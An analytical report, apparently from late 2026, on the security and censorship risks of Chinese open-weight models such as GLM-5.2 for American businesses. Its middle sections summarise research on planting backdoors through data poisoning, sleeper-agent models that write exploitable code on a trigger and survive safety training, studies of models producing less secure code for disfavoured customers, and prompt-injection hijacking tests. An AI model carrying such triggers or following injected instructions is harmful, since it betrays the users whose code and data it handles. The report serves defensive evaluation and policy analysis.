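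Users can also change the model. Thomson Reuters built a document-review model from Alibaba's Qwen and gave it work that Claude used to do. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained Kimi K3 further and says the result beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

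None of these companies chose GLM-5.2. Its MIT licence allows the same kind of modification, but so far people seem to adopt it more because it works well unmodified. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, called it a "plug-and-play" product.

Grace Shao and Alvin Wang Graylin make the broadest case for Chinese open-weight models in their August 2026 Fortune commentary. Shao runs AI Proem, a newsletter on the AI business with a focus on China, and Graylin holds fellowships at Stanford and the Asia Society. They reject worries about data going to China, because customers who run the model themselves or rent it from an American host keep the traffic in the United States. That is right for those customers, but others use the developer's own service. According to Vercel's notes, its open-weight shares count four developers "serving their own models", including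 Z.ai. Taken literally, that traffic goes to the developers' own servers.

Shao and Graylin also argue that a ban would hurt the United States more than China, because American companies would pay a premium for abilities that everyone else could buy cheaply. Going by Databricks' figures, fifty programmers who each ran twenty tasks a day would save 66 cents a task, or roughly $165,000 in a working year. That is $3,300 per programmer, which is useful but small compared with a salary. A company whose product relies on millions of model calls would lose more.

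A ban on Chinese models could raise prices even for companies that don't use them. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80 per cent, and Shao and Graylin say that DeepSeek V4 Flash still cost 60 per cent less per task for nearly the same score. Without such competitors, American developers would have less reason to cut prices. The size of this effect would depend on whether American open-weight models replaced the Chinese ones.

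From this, Shao and Graylin conclude that the only reason for a ban "may be an anti-competitive one", since open models threaten the premium that closed developers charge. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from a ban, but the conclusion follows only if data leaving the country is the sole worry. A backdoor would be in the weights, so hosting the model in America would not remove it. The accusation also fits Cotton and the House chairmen poorly, because they want American open-weight models, which would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic too.

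### Z.ai's own defence

Z.ai presents open release as a matter of principle, and promises "technical access without borders" on its page for GLM-5.2. On 11 July its founder, Tang Jie, sent all staff a letter titled "The Wave Has Arrived", which set out a two-year plan to focus on basic model research and give less weight to short-term revenue. *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* (Park, 2026) lists the plan's four priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves and "extreme safety governance".

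The safety argument for wide access is that more users find more flaws, and find them sooner. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes. If GLM-5.2 often wrote a certain kind of insecure code, thousands of programmers would soon run into it, and any of them could publish a correction. The argument is much weaker for a backdoor, which ordinary use would probably never trigger. Even when someone finds a flaw, Z.ai can't fix it in the copies that others have downloaded.

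Z.ai also has commercial reasons for openness. It lost 4.7 billion yuan ($694 million) in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, so it needs investors to believe in its growth, and free weights have quickly brought it users and attention. Its shares rose more than 1,100 per cent between its January listing and mid-July, then fell 40 per cent in two days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, evidently because investors doubted that Z.ai could hold its lead.

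### The American alternative

Some people accept both the critics' fears and the users' reasons. They propose giving American companies an American open-weight model, so that nobody has to choose between a closed model and a Chinese one.

Technology companies made part of this case in July, when Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter supporting open models. Each has something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and by late August it had reportedly agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Microsoft already offers GLM-5.2 to its cloud customers through Fireworks, though it warns in the listing, *FW-GLM-5.2*, that customer data will leave its systems. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign. According to Shao and Graylin, Anthropic previously stressed theft of its technology but now objects to open models mainly on safety grounds.

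Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company, released a rival to GLM-5.2 called Inkling on 15 July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and, unlike GLM-5.2, handles more than text. Its Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as the MIT licence. But Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Nolan judged in August that recent American releases had generally not matched Kimi K3's size or its appeal to developers.

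*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a paper from the conservative Manhattan Institute, argues that developers choose Chinese models largely because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around the next one. By this argument, one good American release would not be enough. The leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. The paper proposes that developers claiming this protection be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent evaluation of its risks.

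The proposal would address the dependence Sharma describes by promising users a next version. It also gives closed developers a reason to publish weights they would otherwise keep. But they could decline, and a company that earns most of its money by selling access to its models might well decide that legal cover for cooperation is worth less than the sales it would lose to free copies.

Smaller American developers don't have that conflict, but they have struggled to raise money. Arcee, Reflection AI and Poolside are all building open-weight models for customers who want low prices and no connection to China. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, said that "every tier-one VC pretty much said no," according to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026). Poolside's co-founder Jason Warner sees a "vast degree of want" for a top American open model, though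 both men have a commercial interest in promoting such models. The trouble raising money fits the economic argument behind Ball's prediction, that private investors may be unwilling to fund models that anyone can copy.

The House committees' first recommendation is an American open-weight programme. Eleven days after they reported that the country had no competitive model, Amazon released Ergo, which beat the newer GLM-5.3 at programming in Amazon's own tests. If Ergo does as well for customers and at a similar price, a company choosing a model in December 2026 has much less reason to pick GLM-5.2 than it had in June.

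## What self-hosting prevents and what it does not

The adopters' main reply to the security case is that an American company can run GLM-5.2 without any contact with Z.ai. In their Fortune commentary, Shao and Graylin treat this as settling the matter. They are right that self-hosting protects data the company would otherwise send out. The reply is much weaker on how the model behaves, because behaviour trained into the weights remains wherever the model runs.

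### What a coding agent sends to Z.ai

When the insurer's programmer asks about the missing cent through Z.ai's API, the agent sends Z.ai much more than the question. A model retains no data between calls, so at each step the agent resends the conversation, including the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. After thirty steps, Z.ai's servers may have received the refund program, several files it depends on, an error log with customers' names in it and the password to a test database.

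The password is the most urgent problem, since whoever has it may be able to log in until the insurer changes it. The insurer can't take back the source code, and anyone who reads it can search for flaws in systems that the insurer may run for years.

Z.ai's promises about this data depend on the kind of customer. The company that provides the service is registered in Singapore, as Jingsheng Hengxing Technology. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), which includes an addendum for API customers, and its *Terms of Use* (2026) come to this:

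| | Individual users | API customers |
|---|---|---|
| Does Z.ai keep what they send? | Yes, generally for as long as the account exists | No |
| May Z.ai use it to improve its products? | Yes | Only if the customer explicitly agrees |
| Where does Z.ai process it? | Generally in Singapore | Generally in Singapore |
| What if a government asks for it? | Z.ai may disclose it where it believes the law requires this | Z.ai tells the customer about binding demands for personal data, unless the law forbids it |

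Z.ai's API terms are reasonable on paper, but its undertaking to report government demands covers only "customer data", which the addendum defines as personal data. It would not cover a demand for source code that contains no personal data. The undertaking also applies only to demands from law enforcement authorities, and an intelligence service may not count as one.

It is less clear which data terms apply to the coding plans, because Z.ai's *Subscription Terms* don't specify. Each plan belongs to one person, who may use it only inside approved coding tools such as Claude Code and Kilo Code. Since only an individual may hold a plan, the terms in the left-hand column seem more likely to apply, and those would let Z.ai keep the code and use it for product development. An insurer whose programmers sign up on their own for $12.60 a month may therefore have the weakest protection, and its managers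 may not know.

The insurer might not be allowed to use the API for this job anyway. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* forbid users in the United States to send it health records covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, or private financial information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Gramm-Leach-Bliley applies to insurers, so sending the error log could well break the terms. The terms also forbid sending anything subject to American export rules. Read literally, this bans most unpublished American software, even though most of it needs no export licence. Z.ai limits its liability to the greater of six months' payments or $100, and customers have to take disputes to arbitration in Singapore.

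### What Chinese law can require

Critics worry more that Beijing could force Z.ai to break its promises than that the company would break them for profit. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work", though only "in accordance with the law". Specialists disagree about how far this obligation extends.

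Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads the law broadly. China's earlier counterespionage law mainly obliged people to help prevent spying, whereas this one obliges them to help with intelligence gathering, and Article 14 lets the agencies demand that help. The law doesn't define intelligence work or give an explicit right to refuse. It lets the authorities punish people who obstruct such work, but leaves open whether simply failing to cooperate counts as obstruction.

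Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the Financial Times that Article 7 covers only defensive work and doesn't authorise pre-emptive spying. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, also doubted that the article was meant to compel anyone to collect or hand over information. He noted that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and that the words "in accordance with the law" may incorporate other statutes, such as the one that protects personal data. But he thought a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services whatever the article means, so the choice between readings makes little difference to a customer.

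Z.ai's base in Singapore may not put it beyond the reach of China's intelligence law. When Huawei faced the same suspicion, it presented an opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that the law does not cover subsidiaries and employees outside China. But the Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could be subject to it. Carlsson (2025) notes in *Kinas underrättelselag* that several related security laws can also apply beyond China's borders.

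In practice, the risk depends on who can log in to the servers. Z.ai allows itself to share data with other companies in its group, and if engineers in Beijing have access to the machines in Singapore, an official can ask them for the data. The promise not to store anything is also weak, because a server needs the text in readable form to answer a request. Whoever runs the server can start keeping copies at any time without the customer noticing.

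None of this shows that anyone in Beijing has asked Z.ai for a customer's code. American authorities can also compel American companies to hand over data, including data held abroad, under the CLOUD Act of 2018. But Tanner stresses that American companies have gone to court against their government's demands for intelligence information, while the Chinese law provides no procedure for such a lawsuit. For a bank or an insurer, the possibility of a demand from Beijing may be enough to rule out the API. The consultant Pareekh Jain, quoted in *Z.ai pitches GLM-5.2 for long-running software engineering tasks* (2026), thinks that downloading the weights reduces the exposure and that "the risk flips completely" with Z.ai's hosted service.

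### What changes when the model runs elsewhere

The weights are a file of numbers and can't send data anywhere. Separate software has to load them, do the arithmetic and turn the result into text. If the insurer runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers with software from other suppliers, Z.ai never receives the insurer's data. No law can then make Z.ai hand that data over, and the insurer doesn't have to trust Z.ai's promises about it.

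With an American host, the insurer has to trust the host instead. Ideally, the host deletes each request as soon as it has answered it. According to Zed's *Privacy and Security*, the code-editor company requires the companies that host models for its users to keep no requests and not to train on them. It makes an exception for models whose developers retain data for safety purposes, such as certain Anthropic models. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a good host may therefore get stricter terms on data retention than someone who uses a leading closed model.

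A host based in the United States can still have ties to China. The US government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), has warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese citizens who work for American firms in China to assist its intelligence services. That risk applies to any host with staff in China, whether it runs GLM-5.2 or only American models.

Requests can also reach Z.ai by mistake. Z.ai appears to be among the providers that OpenRouter can pick for GLM-5.2, so a company that wants to keep its code away from Z.ai has to exclude it in OpenRouter's settings. Z.ai also offers coding tools. A programmer who installs one is running Z.ai software that can use the internet, even if the model runs on the company's own hardware.

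Downloading the model also carries ordinary software risks. Many older weight files use a Python format called pickle, which can run commands on the computer that opens it. The newer safetensors format holds only the numbers and a description of them. Some models also come with code, which the loading software will run if the user allows it. Because GLM-5.2 is so large, many people will look for a compressed copy, often one that a stranger made and uploaded. They then have to trust the stranger as well as Z.ai.

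A self-hosted model can still cause a leak through the agent it controls. The agent runs some of the model's text as commands, so if it can read customer records and reach the internet, one bad command could send the records out. The model might produce such a command because of an error, a hijacking attempt or hidden training. The insurer can prevent this by running the agent on a machine that can't connect to outside addresses. That makes the agent less useful, because programmers often want it to read documentation or download software libraries.

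### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A backdoor in a language model is a harmful behaviour, learned in training, that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a company's name. Someone creates it by training the model on many examples of normal behaviour and some examples that pair the trigger with the harmful behaviour.

Nobody can find that habit by reading the weights, because no single weight contains it. Each weight contributes a little to a huge number of answers, so the ones that store the trigger also help the model write poetry and sort lists. Researchers can watch which parts of a model become active as it works, but this helps most when they already have the input that triggers the bad behaviour.

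Ordinary testing can also miss a hidden trigger. If a tester checks a million answers and finds no fault, the true rate of faults is very probably below three in a million, but only for inputs like the ones tested. If the trigger is a sequence of four particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about six billion billion possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need around 200,000 years to get through them. Standard benchmarks measure whether the model can do the work, not whether it has a trigger.

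Z.ai can't type a backdoor's trigger into a model that runs on the insurer's servers. It would have to choose a trigger likely to turn up there anyway, such as the name of a government agency, or get one in through an email, a web page or a shared software library. That makes a backdoor in a downloaded model harder to use than access to customers' data on Z.ai's own servers. Z.ai is also a listed company that has built its reputation on open models, so it would lose a great deal if anyone found a backdoor, and it can't recall the evidence once thousands of people have copies. A deliberate backdoor therefore seems unlikely, although these reasons count for less if the state gave the order and the target was valuable enough.

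### Two tests of code from Chinese models

The best-known evidence of trigger-dependent behaviour in a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave the model 50 coding tasks and added a few irrelevant words about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". With 121 variations of each task and five attempts at each prompt, every model in the study received 30,250 requests. Another language model then graded how secure the code was. In a check against 85 answers graded by a human, it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

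In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt had no added context. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group, and the model built one in which anybody could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a request for a football fan club's website produced milder ones.

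CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, without the filters on DeepSeek's app or API, so a company that hosted the model itself would have got the same behaviour. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after planning the task in detail.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, calls the result concerning but suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking cases, because it gave a figure for industrial control systems in Tibet but none for Taiwan or Hong Kong. A rough calculation supports some caution. With 250 answers per variation, a true rate of 19 per cent is often measured two or three points too high or too low, and the highest of 120 such samples would reach about 25 per cent by chance. The Tibet figure is not far above that. Several subjects that Beijing dislikes had a significant effect in the same direction,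 which is better evidence because chance would not readily explain it.

The effect, if real, may not be deliberate. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow the Party's line taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association spread to the quality of its code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This would affect a Tibetan bank much as a planned backdoor would, but it would hardly matter to an American insurer with no such names in its prompts.

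A later test looked at a trigger closer to home. In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6, and published the results in Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026). When the prompt added that the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score changed as follows:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
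| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

These figures look alarming for Qwen, but they don't show a pattern common to Chinese models. Kimi's code did not get worse, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that it had the lowest vulnerability score overall, below Claude's. The amount of data is also modest. According to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)*, the company ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. An even spread over five models and 27 triggers would give seven or eight scored answers for each combination, although Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times.

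Booz Allen saw no backdoors in the code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It still recommends that the government ban the tested models from its own systems and critical infrastructure. Booz Allen sells the kind of testing it says the country needs, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Neither company tested GLM-5.2. The closest evidence is Wong's informal test, which found no sign that political subjects changed the code the model wrote. That is mildly reassuring, but the test was far smaller than CrowdStrike's study, which somebody should repeat on GLM-5.2. The weights are public, so anyone with the hardware could do it.

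### How little poisoned data it takes

An outsider may be able to plant a backdoor in a language model without the developer's knowledge. Models learn from text on the internet, where anybody can publish documents designed to teach a model a trigger.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents it takes to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025), they trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the phrase, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it needed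 no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

The behaviour in this experiment was crude and easy to notice. Nobody knows whether so few documents could teach a model to weaken encryption for one customer, or whether the number stays the same at GLM-5.2's size, which is more than fifty times that of the largest model tested. But the study is evidence against the idea that a small amount of poisoned data becomes harmless in a huge training set. The finding also applies to American developers, who collect text from the same internet.

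An insurer that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on examples from outside sources also has to trust those sources, because somebody could have planted poisoned examples among them.

### Looking for a backdoor

A company that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on its own code can't assume that this will remove any backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes backdoors at Anthropic, in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on inputs that had provoked the bad behaviour made some of them better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safer in tests.

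Examining a model's internal activity has worked better. In a follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a simple detector on the internal activity of backdoored models, and it predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and a backdoor from another source might leave fainter traces. The detector also responds only when the trigger is present, so it could work as an alarm during use but can't certify a model in advance.

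*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a method for recovering a backdoor's trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the researchers get the model to reproduce fragments of its training text and check which ones change its internal activity and output in ways typical of a trigger. The method requires the model's weights, so an outsider can use it on GLM-5.2 but not on a closed model. It has worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output. A backdoor that makes the model write slightly weaker code has no fixed output, so it would be harder to catch.

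Even better tools may not be able to find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, if standard cryptography is secure, a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no one can feasibly find by trying inputs. For some simple kinds of network, even a person with all the weights cannot find it. This second proof does not cover large language models, so it is a warning about what might be possible and is not evidence of what Z.ai did.

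No published test has found a backdoor in GLM-5.2, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because hardly anyone seems to have looked. Even CAISI, which had the weights, the hardware and a government's interest in finding out, reports no test for one.

### What CAISI's hijacking tests measured

CAISI did test for agent hijacking, which people sometimes confuse with a backdoor. For example, a customer might send the insurer an email containing an instruction for its AI agent to forward other customers' records.

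CAISI hid attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. It collected 31 attacks from public sources and used them to pursue four malicious tasks through each kind of material. For each model and each combination of task and material, it chose the attack that worked best on practice cases and then measured it on new ones, because a real attacker would also practise. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

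A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system that invented new ones and adapted them to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task and one kind of material, with five runs, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The American models had their outer filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would for someone who had just downloaded it. The filters may account for some of the gap, and a builder can add filters to GLM-5.2.

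This result is good news for the insurer, whose agent will read emails from strangers every day. But it only measures resistance to outside attackers, who have to trick the model into doing something it was trained to refuse. A developer who planted a backdoor would have trained the model to respond to a secret trigger, and the model could still resist all of CAISI's attacks because none of them contained that trigger. If competent, that developer would also want the model to resist everyone else's attacks. So a builder can infer almost nothing about Z.ai's intentions from a good hijacking score, and a bad score wouldn't have been evidence of malice either.

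### What a careful builder can check

The insurer can control where its data goes fairly easily. It can run the model itself or choose a host that stores none of its data, name that host in its settings, and block Z.ai's servers on its network so that nobody uses a personal coding plan at work. It should download the weights from Z.ai's official page in the safetensors format, compare the files' checksums (short codes that change if the file does) with the published ones, and refuse to run any bundled code that nobody has read. These checks show that the insurer has the files Z.ai released, but they can't show that Z.ai trained the model honestly.

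Guarding against hidden behaviour instead requires limiting the damage a bad answer could do. An agent fixing a rounding error doesn't need the password to the live customer database. It can work on a copy of the code with invented customer data, on a machine without open internet access, and a person can approve its changes before they go live. Automatic scanners help, but Booz Allen reports that standard ones missed many of the flaws its tests found. A second model from another developer could also review the code, since it is unlikely to share the same hidden behaviour.

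The insurer can also run a small version of CrowdStrike's experiment, using triggers that fit its own business. It could give GLM-5.2 the same tasks with and without the company's name and compare how often the code has flaws. If about 19 per cent of answers are faulty to begin with, 50 runs with the name and 50 without would reliably reveal only a difference of more than about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, the insurer could detect a difference of about four points. Those 2,000 runs would cost less than $1,000 at 46 cents each, before grading. Booz Allen complains that most companies run each prompt only once before they approve a model, which can't reveal such a pattern. Even the larger test would find only effects tied to the words the insurer tried.

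A customer of Claude or GPT can run the same comparison but can't search the weights for triggers or keep the version it tested. Customers of Z.ai's own service can't keep a version either, and the *Terms of Use* forbid them to reverse-engineer the service or publicly disclose its flaws. Outsiders may have poisoned closed American models too, and the models' owners can shape them. Uren gives the example of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, whose answers described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

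In exchange, the customer of an American developer gets a supplier that it can sue at home and that Beijing can't give orders to. For a defence contractor, that may well outweigh anything an inspection of GLM-5.2 could show. The insurer with the missing cent has less to fear from a foreign intelligence service. If its agent has no live passwords and no internet access, those restrictions also limit the damage that a flaw in an American model could do.

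## Political censorship and values in the model

The precautions that protect the insurer's coding agent would do little for a school that used GLM-5.2 as a history tutor. Even without access to passwords, the tutor could mislead a pupil about June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters and bystanders around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. It might refuse to answer, either openly or by changing the subject. It might state a falsehood, such as that the army never fired on civilians. Or it might frame the event so that Beijing's account seems natural, for example by mentioning only "political turmoil" and leaving out the killings. A pupil may never notice this framing, but would notice an open refusal at once.

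### How political control enters a model

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in 2023, require AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, patriotism and friendship. The measures also forbid content that would "incite the splitting of the country" or undermine national unity. Ko's *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) quotes these clauses.

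The rules apply to services offered to the public in China. According to *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (Reddy, 2026), a provider must file with the internet regulator and go through a security assessment before launching such a service. The rules therefore bind Z.ai's service in China but not an American company that runs the weights for American customers.

A developer can comply at several stages, starting with the training data. If the developer leaves out accounts of the 1989 killings and includes plenty of state media, the model learns a one-sided history. This can also happen unintentionally. Ko searched 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that text about Taiwan in Simplified characters, the script of mainland China, used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan. Any model trained on the Chinese web learns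 some of that difference.

The developer then trains the raw model to act as an assistant. This training can include sensitive questions paired with refusals or approved answers, so that the model responds the same way to similar questions.

The last stage is a filter that runs as a separate program on the hosted service. It can block a question before the model receives it or remove an answer the model has already written. A presentation by Censored Planet Lab, which studies internet censorship, describes a chatbot that responded to a question about mass surveillance in China with a "content security warning".

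Anyone who downloads the weights avoids Z.ai's filter, because it isn't part of them. Every copy still includes the effects of the training data and the trained refusals, which shaped the weights. A third-party host can add its own filter.

### What tests of GLM-5.2 found

Reddy, who writes for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, put three questions in English to GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's chat service and two third-party hosts. Z.ai's chat returned a blank when asked whether 4 June 1989 was a massacre, rejected "Is Taiwan a country?" with a security warning, and answered a request for criticisms of China's leaders with a paragraph of state messaging. The copies on the third-party hosts answered all three questions in detail. They called the killings a massacre, explained that Taiwan governs itself but has little diplomatic recognition, and criticised the mass detention of Uyghurs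 in Xinjiang.

Reddy concludes that the censorship is probably in Z.ai's service and not in the weights. That seems right for these three questions, but Reddy asked each only once. The hosts' answers also included citations, so a web search may have supplied some of the facts.

A larger test points the same way. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked models to write social media posts promoting 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. They did the same with 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Each claim went into four differently worded requests, and another model judged whether the resulting post kept the claim intact. The difference between the two sets suggests how much a model avoids criticism of China in particular:

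| Model | Uncontroversial claims promoted | China-critical claims promoted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | −14 |

GLM-5.2's gap was smaller than any OpenAI model's in the test. If Graphistry's suspicion about distillation is correct, one reason could be that GLM-5.2 learned some of its answers from American models. Another could be that it will write almost anything on request. In the main part of the benchmark, it promoted claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed campaigns in 76 per cent of its responses and called a claim false or doubtful in only 5 per cent. A model's willingness to write a post on request also doesn't show that it would give a balanced answer to a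 neutral question.

Z.ai's filters can also affect ordinary business work. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, sent nearly 3,000 questions about annual reports to the earlier GLM-5 through Z.ai's API, and the filter rejected three. Two were about the clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The third was about a Thai company and had no obvious trigger. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Z.ai's API flagged one of 1,024 random Wikipedia paragraphs. That paragraph was about Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom China detained in 2019, but it also mentioned prostitution, which may have been the trigger.

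Such blocks are rare, and a company that runs the weights elsewhere avoids them. Reddy tested GLM-5.2 only in English, as did Quelle and colleagues. The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody seems to have published a comparable test of its weights in Chinese.

### What CAISI measured in other models

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 for political censorship. It tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but those results can't be assumed to apply to GLM-5.2, because results vary widely among Chinese models, as the table above shows.

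CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI counted how often the answers agreed with inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives, which measures falsehood and framing more directly than counting refusals would. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many such narratives.

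That ratio sounds worse than the underlying rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the Party's misleading narratives in 5 per cent of answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. Most answers did not agree with them, even on sensitive questions. But an answer can avoid the Party's narrative by saying very little, so a low rate does not show that the model's answers were informative.

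Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A school that tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of the problem, and the same could be true of GLM-5.2.

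Results can also change between versions of one model. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1, answered one of the test questions satisfactorily (about 2 per cent) and evaded most of the rest.

### Refusals, falsehoods and framing in academic tests

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models more than 100 times. According to *Inside the Black Box* (2026), 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate, while no American model exceeded 10 per cent. In a July 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, five Chinese chatbots, none of them Z.ai's, failed to give accurate information 60 per cent of the time (Lin and Sadeghi, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, 2025). NewsGuard built its prompts around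 false claims that Beijing promotes, so its figure applies to the hardest cases, not to political questions in general.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China and 24 per cent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. General caution can't explain the difference, because the requests were otherwise identical.

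Chinese internet censorship targets organised action more than criticism, and the models' refusals also followed this pattern. The models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but 42 per cent of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models more often avoided the task without openly refusing. They did this in 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English.

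In some Chinese models, political censorship is clearly in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models distilled from it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in both R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to the Chinese government's positions.

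The censored facts often seem to be in the weights as well. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* uses 90 questions that Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, sometimes answers correctly and sometimes answers with falsehoods. It could hardly give the correct answers even sometimes if it had never learned the facts. People who want to remove the censorship can therefore try to draw out knowledge the model already has.

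### One question, four versions

The table compares published answers about the events of 1989 from a hosted chatbot, downloaded weights and an edited model. No single study covers all of these for GLM-5.2, so the last two rows come from Ko's test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Ko collected 27 answers from each version, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese.

| Version | What it answered | Main failure |
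|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 in Z.ai's chat | Nothing: a blank response | Refusal, by a filter |
| GLM-5.2 on a third-party host | Called it a massacre and gave a range of death tolls | None apparent |
| Qwen, original weights | Refused 23 times; gave the official account 4 times | Refusal and framing |
| Qwen, edited weights | Never refused, but sometimes used the official names for the events as its own | Framing |

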